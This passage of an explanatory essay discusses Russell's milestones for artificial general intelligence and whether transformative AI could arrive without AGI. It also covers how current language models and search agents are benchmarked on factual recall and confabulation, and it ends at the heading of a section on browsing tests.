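# Milestones for Artificial General Intelligence and the Case for Transformative AI Without It

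## What AGI, transformative AI and a milestone mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches capable humans across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is AI that changes society on a very large scale, usually one comparable to the Industrial Revolution. People who write about the future of AI often treat the arrival of one as the arrival of the other, although a system's abilities are distinct from its effects on society. A milestone is an ability that somebody thinks AGI requires and that a given system either has or lacks. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell described four that machines still lacked, and his list can be used to assess how far AI has come since.

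### Ability and effect

People use "AGI" to mean different things. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, notes that some apply the term to Gato, a single model that can do many different tasks, while most reserve it for systems with at least human-level general competence. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, prefers "general-purpose AI", meaning systems that can quickly learn to perform at a high level in any setting where humans, or groups of humans, perform well. This standard is higher than the usual one because it includes speed of learning and compares the system with whole organisations as well as individuals. Other researchers have tried to quantify AGI.

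The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. According to AISafety.info, he requires an impact at least as big as that of the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, each of which raised economic growth many times over. (The term is unrelated to the transformer, the network design behind most language models.) The forecaster Ajeya Cotra says a "virtual professional", a program that can do most remote jobs, would meet this standard. Some writers set a lower one. The AI researcher Sammy Martin, who argued in 2020 that a system lacking several abilities could still transform society, had in mind an impact on the scale of nuclear power or nuclear weapons.

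Karnofsky thinks AI could be transformative without being AGI. His example is a process for automating scientific and technological advancement (PASTA), a system that could do the research and development that human scientists and engineers now do. He argues that this would be enough for explosive effects, even if the system did not qualify as AGI. It might be useless at teaching a class or settling a dispute between neighbours, but it would still produce many new medicines, materials and machines.

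In the opposite case, AGI exists but is not transformative. A government could build a system with every human cognitive ability and keep it in one guarded laboratory. By ability, the system would be AGI from its first day, but nothing outside the laboratory would change. Russell gives a similar warning that corporations, elites or countries may hoard general-purpose AI, and that economic incentives may sometimes slow its spread. But he does not expect the effects to stay small. He estimates that general-purpose AI could raise everyone on Earth to a living standard that only about the top eighth of Americans now exceed, which would increase world output from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. The last rise of that size in output per person took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010. So AGI could be hoarded in principle, but hoarding seems more likely to delay its wider effects than to prevent them.

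### Why researchers list abilities

Russell rejects the idea of measuring machines' progress towards AGI on a single scale of intelligence. A search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and the reverse is true of a chess program. For the same reason, he expects no single moment at which AI overtakes human intelligence. By the time a system is general across every branch of intelligence, it will already be far ahead of people in many of them. AISafety.info similarly forecasts that before AI reaches human level at every task, it will probably be vastly superhuman at some important ones and still weaker than humans at others. Such an uneven profile is commonly called "jagged". If profiles are uneven, a list of separate abilities is more informative than a single score, and Russell drew up such a list.

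### Russell's four missing abilities

The list appears in the third chapter of *Human Compatible*, "How Might AI Progress in the Future?", under the headings "Language and common sense", "Cumulative learning of concepts and theories", "Discovering actions" and "Managing mental activity". It reflects Russell's view that a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its goals. On this view, perceiving, learning and reasoning matter because they help the machine act well.

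Language comes first because so much human knowledge is recorded in it. A machine that really understood language could take in what more than a hundred billion people have learned instead of rediscovering it from raw sensory data. But a machine needs knowledge to read, and it would get most of its knowledge by reading. Russell's example is a school question about whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass is the best surface for a roller-skate race. To answer it, a machine has to parse the sentence and know that people will be wearing the skates and skating on the surface.

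Cumulative learning means retaining concepts and skills and building new ones on them. Russell's main example is the detection of gravitational waves in 2015. Physicists recognised the signal from two merging black holes because they knew what shape to look for from general relativity, which rested on centuries of earlier concepts such as mass, force and acceleration. He thinks that no system could get from the raw sensory data of all those centuries to the same conclusion in one leap. A machine that learns cumulatively would need to work out for itself which facts are relevant to a new problem, and to invent concepts. In his small example of inventing a concept, a robot watching backgammon sees that players sometimes move three or four pieces where they usually move one or two. It can state the rule much more briefly once it has the concept of a "double", two dice showing the same number.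 Programs could already handle simple cases like this one in 2019, but for complex theories the number of possible new concepts becomes enormous.

Russell calls the discovery of actions the most important step towards human-level AI. People plan their lives in large units. Buying a plane ticket involves an immense number of tiny movements, but a traveller thinks of it as one action and combines it with others into a plan of a dozen steps. Given a ready-made hierarchy of actions, algorithms could already build and carry out complex plans, but nobody knew how a machine could construct the hierarchy. Engineers can train a robot to stand up by rewarding it when its head is far from the ground, but then they have supplied the idea of standing. Russell wants the robot to discover for itself that standing up is a useful action because it makes walking, shaking hands and looking over a wall possible.

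Managing mental activity, technically called metareasoning, means deciding what to think about, for how long, and when to stop. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, does this in a limited way by choosing which lines of play to explore further. Its task is easy in one respect, because its units of computation are all of the same kind. Russell guesses that Lee did no more than a few thousand units of thinking per move, but these were of many kinds. Lee could divide the board into smaller contests, set himself a goal such as keeping a group of stones alive, or dismiss a whole class of moves at once. In 2019 nobody knew how to organise such varied thinking in a machine.

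Russell describes the breakthroughs slightly differently in different places. In an interview, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he again names four, but he replaces the book's discovery of actions with reasoning and planning over long time scales, which he again picks as the most important. The two descriptions are compatible, since the purpose of high-level actions is to plan far ahead. The 2022 essay mentions language, long-range decisions and the cumulative use of knowledge, but not the management of thought. In an online comment in early 2020, Sammy Martin gave the four shorter names: "human-like language comprehension", cumulative learning, the discovery of "new action sets", and a system's management of its own thinking. "Action set" is his phrase for the range of actions an agent can choose among. His summary omits the common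 sense that Russell had paired with language.

### Two milestones from older lists

Martin wrote that somebody who drew up the list thirty years earlier would have added perception and object recognition, and somebody who did so sixty years earlier would also have added "efficient logical reasoning from known facts". These two additions and Russell's four make six milestones.

Martin cites no list from 1960 or 1990, so this is a conjecture, though the dates fit what happened later. According to Russell, in *Human Compatible*, Alan Robinson's algorithm for general-purpose logical reasoning was one of the major successes of the decade or so after 1956. Object recognition advanced dramatically only from about 2011, with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In February 2020 Russell told an interviewer for the Carnegie Council (2020), an ethics institute, that the previous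 decade was roughly the one "where we figured out vision". He expected the new decade to do the same for language, though not perfectly. Vision is not perfect either, so that milestone has been "passed" only in a loose sense. In 2022 Russell noted that deep learning systems still often fail on cases unlike their training data and rely on accidental patterns in it.

An actual early list appears in the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop, where the field officially began. Its goals were to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves. These goals include language and something close to the concept-building half of cumulative learning, but the ones Russell quotes don't mention perception or logic by name. This partly supports Martin, since some items have stayed on the list for more than sixty years, but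 past lists were probably less tidy than his reconstruction.

The history shows that milestones get passed. Each generation lists what its own machines cannot do, and abilities that once looked like obstacles on the way to general intelligence have become ordinary engineering without producing general intelligence.

The present list may not be complete. Martin's three lists shrink from six items to five to four because he made the older ones by adding to Russell's, so the shrinking doesn't show that the field is working through a fixed set of problems. Real researchers in 1960 may have overlooked abilities whose absence became noticeable only once machines were good enough for it to matter, and researchers in 2019 may have done the same. Under the heading "More things missing?", Russell writes that it is "not obvious that anything else of great significance is missing", and adds that the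 only way to be sure is to build the system and see what happens. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book, "Human Compatible"*, reads him as saying that the four seem necessary and that more breakthroughs may follow them.

We also can't infer much about dates from the length of the list. Russell often recalls that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction within a day of reading the newspaper report of his remark.

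### The machinery of current systems

Most of the systems in this debate are built around a language model, a neural network that learns to predict text, typically the next word in a sequence. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, adjusts these parameters until the network predicts huge amounts of data well. Developers then usually train the model further to answer questions, reason and act.

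Much of the further training is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. The technique is older than language models, and Russell mentions its use on backgammon, which has about 10<sup>19</sup> positions, and Go, which has about 10<sup>170</sup>. A language model may, for example, attempt a mathematics problem and receive a score that depends on whether its final answer is right.

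Run-time computation is the computation a system does after training, each time somebody uses it. AlphaGo performs millions or billions of units of computation for every move. A language model can use more run-time computation by writing a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

In Russell's textbook sense, an agent is anything that perceives and acts, even a thermostat. In current discussions of AI, the word refers more narrowly to a system that chooses a series of actions to reach a goal. Developers turn a language model into an agent by adding a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop. The model generates an action, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model then generates the next action.

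### Three senses of "reached by scaling"

Scaling means improving a system by adding parameters, data or computation, without a new kind of method. A claim that scaling reached a milestone can mean at least three things.

On the strictest reading, the ability appeared through more pretraining alone, when developers made the network larger and gave it more data to predict.

A broader reading of scaling also includes more reinforcement learning and more run-time computation. Both fit the definition above because the techniques already existed and developers used far more of them. But somebody had to choose the tasks and the rewards, and an ability that depends on those choices may not extend to tasks where nobody can say what to reward.

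On the loosest reading, a milestone counts as reached by scaling even if the ability first needed a new method, which developers then scaled up. Strictly, the credit for such a milestone belongs to an invention, but people still attribute it to scaling when the invention needed a great deal of data and computation to be useful. Robinson's algorithm for logical reasoning is clearly an invention. Object recognition is harder to classify, because Russell traces the early work on deep learning to the lean years after the 1980s AI boom collapsed, about two decades before the dramatic results.

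Much of the disagreement about Russell's list depends on these readings. In 2022 Russell called it overly optimistic to suggest that AI simply needs more data or computing power. He pointed out that the language systems of that time processed thousands of times more text than any human has ever read, yet their understanding was still brittle and often parrot-like. That is an argument against pretraining alone. It applies less to reinforcement learning or run-time computation, which developers had barely begun to scale in language models. Rohin Shah had already objected, in his newsletter on the book, that powerful AI might come from learning alone, without the conceptual breakthroughs that Russell describes, and that the research agendas of OpenAI and DeepMind seemed to rest on that belief. "Learning alone" would cover both a system that owed everything to pretraining and one that owed most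 of its skill to reinforcement learning.

Some of Russell's entries call for a new method more than others. He suspects that progress on language may be gradual rather than a single breakthrough, with a program that knows enough facts able to read well enough to learn more. He accepts that the advance on discovering actions could come at any moment if somebody combined existing ideas in the right way. A harness makes it even harder to tell where an ability comes from. If a model keeps notes in a file that its harness provides, its ability to remember depends on both the model and the software, and making the model bigger may have had little to do with it.

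For each of the six milestones, we need to establish whether any system has the ability and, if so, whether it took more pretraining alone, more reinforcement learning and run-time computation as well, or a new method.

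## Why a system with missing abilities might still transform society

In late 2020, Sammy Martin argued that a language model might reach human level at language and change society without reaching most of Russell's other milestones. People often expect little from AI until researchers close such gaps. Martin made his case in a few comments to Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who expected more from language models than Martin did.

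### The exchange of 2020

Both men were reacting to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had presented that spring, and to evidence that such models improve predictably as developers scale them up. On 29 October the pseudonymous writer gwern (2020) drew attention to a new OpenAI paper on the subject in a post titled *"Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling", Henighan et al 2020 {OA}*. In the comments on the website LessWrong, Kokotajlo asked where human performance would fall on the paper's graphs. He had already asked this about text prediction, so that he could extend the trend line to see when a model would match people.

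Martin replied that he didn't see why a system that predicts text at human level should be at human level in everything. The two had nearly bet on the underlying question during a forecasting tournament, which was whether scaling up GPT-like systems alone would bring AI close to AGI. His argument runs as follows.

1. If the trends continue, scaling will give a language model roughly human ability at predicting text, and with it a human-like comprehension of language.
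2. The other missing milestones are separate problems. Scaling a text predictor won't solve them along the way, and simple additions to it won't either, because they are about as hard as language comprehension.
3. A system with human-level language but without those other abilities would still have very large effects on society.

If all three premises hold, the result is "very transformative AI but not AGI", with "2 (maybe 3?) breakthroughs remaining". His comments make clear that two of these are discovering new action sets and managing mental activity for long-term planning. He saw no progress on either in GPT-3. The possible third is presumably cumulative learning, where he thought GPT-3 was making some progress but might need help from reinforcement learning.

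Martin imagined that a much larger successor to GPT-3 would be very strange to talk to, like an articulate person with amnesia who makes things up. It would write excellent text, but it wouldn't be an agent, plan far ahead, or have goals for the outside world. He thought people find such a system hard to picture, and tend to imagine a human in a box instead, because language and purposeful action have always gone together in human beings. This is a reason to distrust the image of a human in a box, but it isn't evidence that machines can have one ability without the other. Martin acknowledged that a text predictor might surprise him with humanlike planning, because nobody knows very clearly how modular intelligence is.

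The premise that a system with missing abilities might still transform society got the least attention. Martin asserted it, gave persuasion as a likely use, and thought the effects could plausibly come within ten years. Kokotajlo agreed with the premise, so neither had to defend it.

### How large a transformation

Martin used "transformative" in a limited sense, which makes the argument much easier to accept. He compared AI's impact to that of nuclear power or weapons, and later in the exchange he ruled out "Radically Transformative" effects, such as a new Industrial Revolution or an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI.

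His vocabulary matches a three-level scheme that Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone proposed in 2019. Narrowly transformative AI causes practically irreversible change in one area of life, such as warfare or education. Transformative AI causes such change across most important areas of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI changes the basic measures of human progress and welfare, on the scale of the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky's definition corresponds to the radical level. Martin used the term for the middle level, but his examples arguably fit the narrow level better, since nuclear weapons transformed war and diplomacy but left much of daily life unchanged.

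The argument is strong at the narrow level. A system for persuasion doesn't need to choose its own goals or plan a campaign, because a political party or an advertiser will do both. It only has to be very good at writing what will persuade a given reader, and human-level language ability might be enough.

At the middle level, the system has to be useful in many kinds of work, but people can often fill in for what it lacks. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, an assessment by a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that a new technology rarely has to replace a human all at once and can usually complement people instead, though with some inefficiency. A lawyer might decide which arguments are worth developing and leave the drafting to a model. A machine with quite different gaps could also have effects of this size. If it could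 drive cars, load dishwashers and work on an assembly line but do no science, it would transform the economy without being AGI.

The inefficiency matters more as the standard rises. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, and a model can do nine hours' worth of it almost instantly, but the last hour needs an ability that the model lacks. The person can now do ten such jobs in the time one used to take, but no more, however good the model becomes at its share. In general, if the model can do a share *s* of the work, output per person rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*), which is 2 when the share is a half, 10 when it is nine-tenths and 100 when it is 99 per cent. This assumes nobody can reorganise the work to avoid the gap, so the real limit may be higher. But it shows why a single missing ability could be tolerable at the lower levels and a serious obstacle at the radical one.

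Missing abilities are a serious obstacle for the particular system Martin described. Karnofsky's PASTA also lacks some abilities, but they are ones research doesn't need, such as teaching a class. Martin's system lacks long-range planning, control over what it thinks about, and perhaps cumulative learning, which scientists use all day. If people supplied these abilities, research would speed up, but human attention would limit how fast it could go. So the size of the effects depends on which abilities are missing as well as how many.

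Some people accept that language models will stop short of AGI and also doubt that they will transform much. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), wrote that he was surer than ever that language models would not scale to AGI. He put the combined chance that they would become a transformative technology, bring about the Singularity (a runaway acceleration of technology) or kill everyone at only about 20 per cent. Since he grouped "transformative" with the Singularity and human extinction, he was probably using a higher standard than Martin's, and the two may disagree less than they seem to.

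### A lasting state or a short phase

Kokotajlo accepted that text prediction might reach human level long before AI in general did, but he thought the two might also arrive together. He suggested that developers might retrain the predictor as an agent fairly easily, or build it into a larger system that plans by tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves. *Building AGI Using Language Models* sketches such a design, in which the language model lists the available actions and estimates their results. Martin expected such a system to understand language well but act very stupidly, and both men thought this might be the root of their disagreement.

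Those suggestions contradict Martin's premise that the other milestones are about as hard as language. Kokotajlo also replied, without disputing that premise, that a good enough text predictor might automate many jobs and earn an enormous amount of money. The profits would prompt a boom in investment, which would lead to AGI. Someone who believes this can accept Martin's whole argument and add only that the state he describes will be brief.

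How brief this period is depends on whether more funding can produce the missing breakthroughs. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, quoted by Martin, expects AI to be "merely very powerful" for a time before it becomes "incredibly powerful". It might produce 50 per cent GDP growth in the earlier period and 100 per cent in the later one. He thinks the gap is likely to be years, rather than months or decades. Both growth rates far exceed anything in Martin's scenario, so Christiano's estimate doesn't apply directly, but it gives an idea of what "short" might mean.

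Martin also quotes the essayist Scott Alexander on why progress might speed up. For most of history, more money meant more food, more people and therefore more researchers. Alexander thinks this link has broken and that AI could restore it, because anyone with money could build more AI systems to do research. The systems wouldn't have to be much smarter than humans, but they would have to be capable of research, which is where Martin's system is weakest.

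A more modest version requires only that AI help human AI researchers. Some forecasters think that scaling up existing approaches alone could multiply AI research labour tenfold. Full automation would probably need some new components, but they expect the faster progress to supply these quickly. They also doubt that the components would look like great breakthroughs, just as running a language model in a loop to make an agent did not. Sceptics reply that machine-learning research is limited by computing power for experiments rather than by engineers' hours, so extra labour would speed it up much less.

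If money can't buy the breakthroughs, the phase could last a long time. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a slow scenario in which agents struggle to find the information they need, move badly between subtasks and don't know when to revise a plan. In this scenario, fixing these problems takes further breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer or reasoning models, and only one arrives. Its picture of agents in 2025 as mostly poor is out of date, but its general point, that investment can pay for more people and computers without producing the needed breakthroughs, doesn't depend on that picture.

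A very short phase would create a different problem for Martin. Societies take time to adopt things, so if the phase lasted only a few months, AGI might arrive before the incomplete system had transformed very much. In a discussion Martin had started earlier in 2020, one commenter observed that having an AI that does medical diagnosis in a laboratory is different from using it in every hospital. The same commenter thought that how strange the world gets before AI takes off depends on what else people automate first, and asked whether an AI teacher or an AI researcher is easier to build. Another commenter added that a group with a promising new method might well apply it to AI research before selling anything, since its programmers already know that field and could skip the marketing. Kokotajlo's version allows more time, because an investment boom has to wait until the system is making money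 or investors are convinced that it will.

### Whether the abilities are separable

Martin's argument fails if a model can't reach human level at language without acquiring the other abilities. But machines often have one ability without the others that accompany it in people. In debates about GPT-3, some people compared its fluency to the chess skill of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997. If a program could do so well on language without (arguably) being able to reason, language might be another task, like board games, that needs less general intelligence than people had assumed.

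Deep Blue proves that a machine can have one ability and lack the rest. Martin's scenario also requires that work on language not produce the other abilities as a by-product, which is much harder to defend than the same claim about chess. Text contains proofs, plans, instructions and accounts of long projects. A model may have to do the mathematics to predict the next line of a proof as well as a mathematician could. It may need to know a good deal about planning to predict what an experienced manager will write about a project in trouble. Taken to its limit, this argument suggests that any system able to predict all human text at human level would be AGI, which would make Martin's scenario impossible. gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) similarly argues that neural networks in general develop more sophisticated abilities as they grow, without researchers having to design each one separately.

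Martin could reply that much of any text is easy to predict, and a model that has memorised enough quotations and stock phrases can score well on average while failing at common sense. The proofs and the difficult decisions make up a small part of what it reads. A model could therefore match people's average score without matching them on the passages that require planning. But it is doubtful whether such a model would deserve the description "human-like language comprehension", and Martin's argument infers comprehension from the score without defending that inference.

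Russell's list also may not divide intelligence in the right places. Earlier in 2020, Martin had presented a different list of missing abilities alongside it: causal models, compositionality (grasping a whole from its parts and their arrangement), abstract rules, hierarchical structure, the transfer of lessons from one task to another, and common sense. Several of these are relevant to more than one of Russell's entries. Better causal models, for example, would help a system read, learn and plan. A single advance might therefore help reach two of Russell's milestones, or one milestone might require several advances. "2 (maybe 3?)" is the number of items left on one list, so the number of discoveries researchers still have to make could be quite different.

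Abilities can also be partly separable. Martin himself credited GPT-3 with some progress on cumulative learning. If training on text brings a little of each missing ability, the resulting system will be weak in several areas but not entirely incapable in any, and its usefulness will depend on how much harm those weaknesses do.

### Gradual progress or a sudden jump

Christiano disagrees on this point with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Martin illustrated the dispute with a hypothetical AI that is good at perception, language, cumulative learning and discovering actions, but mediocre or bad at managing its own mental activity. Such a system might have all the facts and methods it needed for a research problem, but spend nearly all its time on a detail instead of the main difficulty. Martin guessed that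 Christiano would expect this AI to be reasonably capable compared with one that was good at everything, while MIRI would expect it to be much less capable, and he asked whether he was on the right track.

Martin's premise about society depends on Christiano being roughly right. If capability jumps when a system gains its last missing ability, a system that still lacks one will not do much, and large effects will come only from AGI or something close to it. Even Christiano's view supports the 2020 scenario less than it may seem to, because the AI in the example has one weakness, while the text predictor in the scenario has two or three.

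The usual argument for gradual progress is an analogy with other technologies. If people can do something well after a year of work, they can usually do it slightly less well a little sooner, because most technologies combine many small innovations and still function without some of them. Martin gives the example of guns, which were at first worse than crossbows. The fifteenth-century arquebus was easier to use than a crossbow and did more damage, but it was slower to fire and much less accurate. Muskets and later rifles improved on it. Each invention was fairly sudden, but guns became more useful gradually, and armies could make some use of them at every stage.

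Nuclear weapons are Martin's example of the opposite. He also used them as a comparison for the size of AI's effects, but here he is concerned with how suddenly they arrived. A fission chain reaction does not happen until many breakthroughs come together. He wrote that a Manhattan Project with enriched uranium, but without the methods to simulate the bomb's implosion, would have had some mostly useless metal. This detail is imprecise, since the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima did not use implosion, but the physics supports his broader point because less than a critical mass does not produce even a small explosion.

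Powered flight also arrived suddenly. Martin attributes this mostly to neglect, because so few people were working on it that the Wright brothers could make several advances in a row before anyone else did. Neglect is unlikely to cause a jump in AI, because even slightly worse systems would be valuable and many groups are trying to build them. A jump in AI would more likely come from the nature of intelligence, as the jump in explosives came from the nature of the atom. Rob Bensinger of MIRI illustrated the problem with what he called an unfair caricature, in which two people argue about a chain-reaction bomb before anyone understands nuclear physics. One thinks of it as an improved TNT and the other as a small sun, and they can't settle the disagreement by studying the history of explosives.

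History can still provide a starting estimate. AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same gain. For example, computer chess ratings gained a bit over five years' worth at once in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology, and the group had verified only around five of them. GPT-3 was a small jump, which someone who charted scores on a standard test of text prediction estimated at a year or two ahead of the previous trend. However, that result concerns a single ability, and MIRI's claim is about what happens when a system gains the last of several abilities that work together.

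The best-known evidence for such a threshold is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two are close relatives, but only humans build cities and spacecraft. If a small change in the brain made that much difference, an AI slightly short of general intelligence might be of little use to the economy.

Christiano's answer, which Martin thought people had neglected, is that chimpanzees are nearly useless to us because evolution selected them for survival and reproduction in their own surroundings, where a talent for technology counted for little, rather than for usefulness. Humans are also better at the things chimpanzees' lives demand, but by a much smaller margin. AI developers select for usefulness directly, so their equivalent of a chimpanzee should have a decent fraction of the value of a human-level system. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success less to superior individual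 brains than to language, which lets a group share and accumulate what its members discover. If so, the comparison between the species doesn't show that individual intelligence has a threshold.

This removes an argument for a jump but doesn't provide much of one against it. As Martin understood the two sides, they agree that evolution selected only weakly for general intelligence. Christiano concludes that evolutionary history is a poor guide to the course of AI, so we should rely on the pattern of other technologies. MIRI seems to see the same fact as a reason to expect a jump. Martin agreed, with low confidence, that gradual progress was more likely. He suspected that an AI proficient at some of Russell's abilities and seriously deficient in another would be much more capable than the AI of 2020 and less capable than very advanced AI, but he said he didn't know how seriously to take this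 intuition.

Another argument for a jump is that the first AGI might have some valuable property that nothing before it had, so that the property would go from zero to a high level at once. AI Impacts give the example of the first aeroplane, which did not fly far or fast but was already 40 feet wide. They reply that properties which start high tend to be unimportant. If a new property could revolutionise the economy, it would show up in something that people already measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit, and older technologies would already have made progress there. They add that the first AGI might run on a great many computers soon after its invention, but so does a new audio player, with little effect because each copy replaces one that was only slightly worse. Likewise, if incomplete AI systems were already doing much of the world's work, AGI would be an improvement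 on them rather than on a world without AI.

Gradual progress in abilities can produce a sudden change in effects. In the earlier arithmetic, when a model goes from doing 90 per cent of a job to 99 per cent, the limit on output rises from ten times to a hundred times, and at 100 per cent the limit set by human labour disappears. Each step might require only a modest improvement in the model. Christiano could then be right that a system with one weak ability is quite capable, even if MIRI is also right that repairing the weakness makes an enormous difference. Effects like those of nuclear power could come well before the last step, but effects like those of an industrial revolution might not come until people were needed for very little of the work.

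## Finding and reasoning from known facts

Reasoning from known facts, the oldest of the six milestones, covers two abilities that people often treat as one: finding the facts relevant to a question, and deriving what follows from several facts at once. A library catalogue helps only with finding, and a pocket calculator only with deriving.

Hard factual questions usually require both finding facts and reasoning from them. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, includes a question about three boxers who fought at the 1960 Olympics. It identifies each man only by his nationality and a detail of his career, and the answer is the sum of their birth years. A solver has to identify the three men, find their birth years, and add them to get 5,821.

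### Why derivation explodes

If a program has 1,000 facts, and any two of them might together imply something new, it has 499,500 pairs to try. If some conclusions need three facts, it also has 166,167,000 triples to try, and if some need four, more than 41 billion sets of four. The number of ways to choose *k* facts from *n* is *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!), which is close to *n*<sup>*k*</sup>/*k*! when *n* is much larger than *k*. Ten times as many facts therefore means about a thousand times as many triples.

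Conclusions add to the problem because each one becomes a new fact. If every pair of the original facts produced one conclusion, the next round would start with 500,500 facts and about 125 billion pairs. Nearly all of this work is wasted. For example, nothing interesting follows from combining "Ghana is in Africa" with "copper conducts electricity". Faster computers don't help much, since a machine a thousand times faster can check the triples of only ten times as many facts.

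Early researchers looked for ways to skip most of the combinations. Robinson's algorithm, called resolution, combines two statements only if one contains a claim that the other denies. From "either Socrates is not a man or he is mortal" and "Socrates is a man", it derives that Socrates is mortal. To prove something, the program assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction. Later versions required every step to use that assumption or something derived from it, which kept the program from combining facts unrelated to the proof.

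The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program for diagnosing serious infections, had several hundred rules and worked backwards from possible conclusions. To test whether a particular bacterium was the cause, it considered only the rules that ended in that conclusion, looked for evidence that their conditions were met, and asked the doctor for any missing information.

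Indexes made it faster to find known facts. An inverted index lists, for each word, the documents that contain it, so a search program can compare a few short lists instead of reading the whole collection. Theorem provers use similar indexes to fetch only the statements whose form fits the next step.

All these methods reduced the search, but none made it small in general, because a long proof still involves many choices. They also required people to write the facts in a formal notation. This approach let machines reach the milestone in narrow, tidy subjects, but not for the large body of knowledge that exists only in ordinary prose.

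### How a current system answers a question

A language model can answer many factual questions from its weights (parameters). Pretraining adjusts the weights so that "Canberra" becomes a very probable next word after a question about the capital of Australia, but it doesn't store each fact as a separate entry. Producing a word takes roughly the same computation however many facts the training data contained, so recall avoids the explosion. Recall works best for facts that appear often in the training data.

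When recall fails, the model often confabulates, or "hallucinates" in the more common term, producing a false answer as fluently as a true one. Even if it gives the correct birth year only slightly more probability than other years, some year is still the most probable continuation. Developers can make this worse by counting only correct answers, because a wrong guess then lowers the score no more than declining to answer. When Cheng and colleagues tested two OpenAI models without tools, o3 answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 56 per cent. But o3 declined to answer only 2 per cent, against 13 per cent for GPT-5, and more of the answers it gave were wrong.

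Retrieval-augmented generation makes a model less dependent on what it memorized in training. A search program picks a few documents relevant to the question from a collection and puts them into the model's context window. The model writes an answer based on them. Some search programs rank documents by the words they share with the question. Others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

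This method fails when the search misses a necessary document. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, measured how often that happens with very hard questions and a collection of 100,195 web documents. When they entered the whole question as the query, keyword search placed only 1.2 per cent of the necessary documents among its top five results, and the best embedding program placed 14.5 per cent. Such questions describe people and events indirectly, so the right page may share hardly any words with the question.

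An agent can recover from a poor first search by using what it finds to write the next query. For the question about the boxers, it might identify the British one from the name of the opponent he defeated, look up his birth year, and then repeat the process for the other two. An agent may not need an index. In one set of experiments in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), agents search the same document collection directly with a computer's terminal tools.

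Agents fail if they stop searching too soon. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 made more than 20 searches per question, whereas Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, averaged fewer than one despite explicit instructions to use the search tool. More run-time computation helps. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B from low to high, its searches rose from about 2 to 24 per question and its accuracy from 13 to 35 per cent.

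After finding the facts, the system has to combine them. Training has made some next steps far more probable than others, so a language model can write out one or a few promising lines of reasoning instead of trying every combination. But its steps aren't guaranteed to be logically valid, as a resolution prover's are, and it can take a step that only resembles a valid one.

### Tests of recall

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, tested recall alone. They started from 4,326 short questions that OpenAI had released in 2024, corrected faulty answers, and removed near-duplicates, including most of the 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They kept 1,000 difficult ones. One asks for the famous drummer who opened a fish taco restaurant in Norco, California, in 2004. (It was Travis Barker.)

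Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, answering 55 per cent of the questions correctly, followed by GPT-5 with 51 per cent. Claude Opus 4 attempted only about a third of the questions and got 54 per cent of those right, no better than GPT-5 did on the 95 per cent it attempted. Haas and colleagues give no human score, but very few people could answer many of these questions from memory. So although a score of 55 per cent shows poor reliability, it probably reflects recall far above human level.

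AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, penalises guessing. It has 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. Right answers earn points, wrong answers lose them, and refusals score zero, so the index runs from −100 to 100. At first, only a handful of models scored above zero. According to Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later led with 33, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 by September 2026, and the latest leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, has 54.

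These are large gains in a short time, but confabulation is still common. On the latest leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest share of correct answers, 68 per cent, and an index of 46. The difference implies that it answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly. So when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two times in three instead of declining to answer.

Remembering more and confabulating less seem to require different things. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) tentatively attributed the top accuracy of xAI's Grok 4 to its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters, and to the amount of computation in its pretraining. But Claude 4.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small model, had the lowest rate of wrong answers in place of refusals, at 28 per cent, less than a third of GPT-5's. A low rate isn't much of an achievement by itself, because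 a model can get one by refusing nearly everything.

### Tests of browsing

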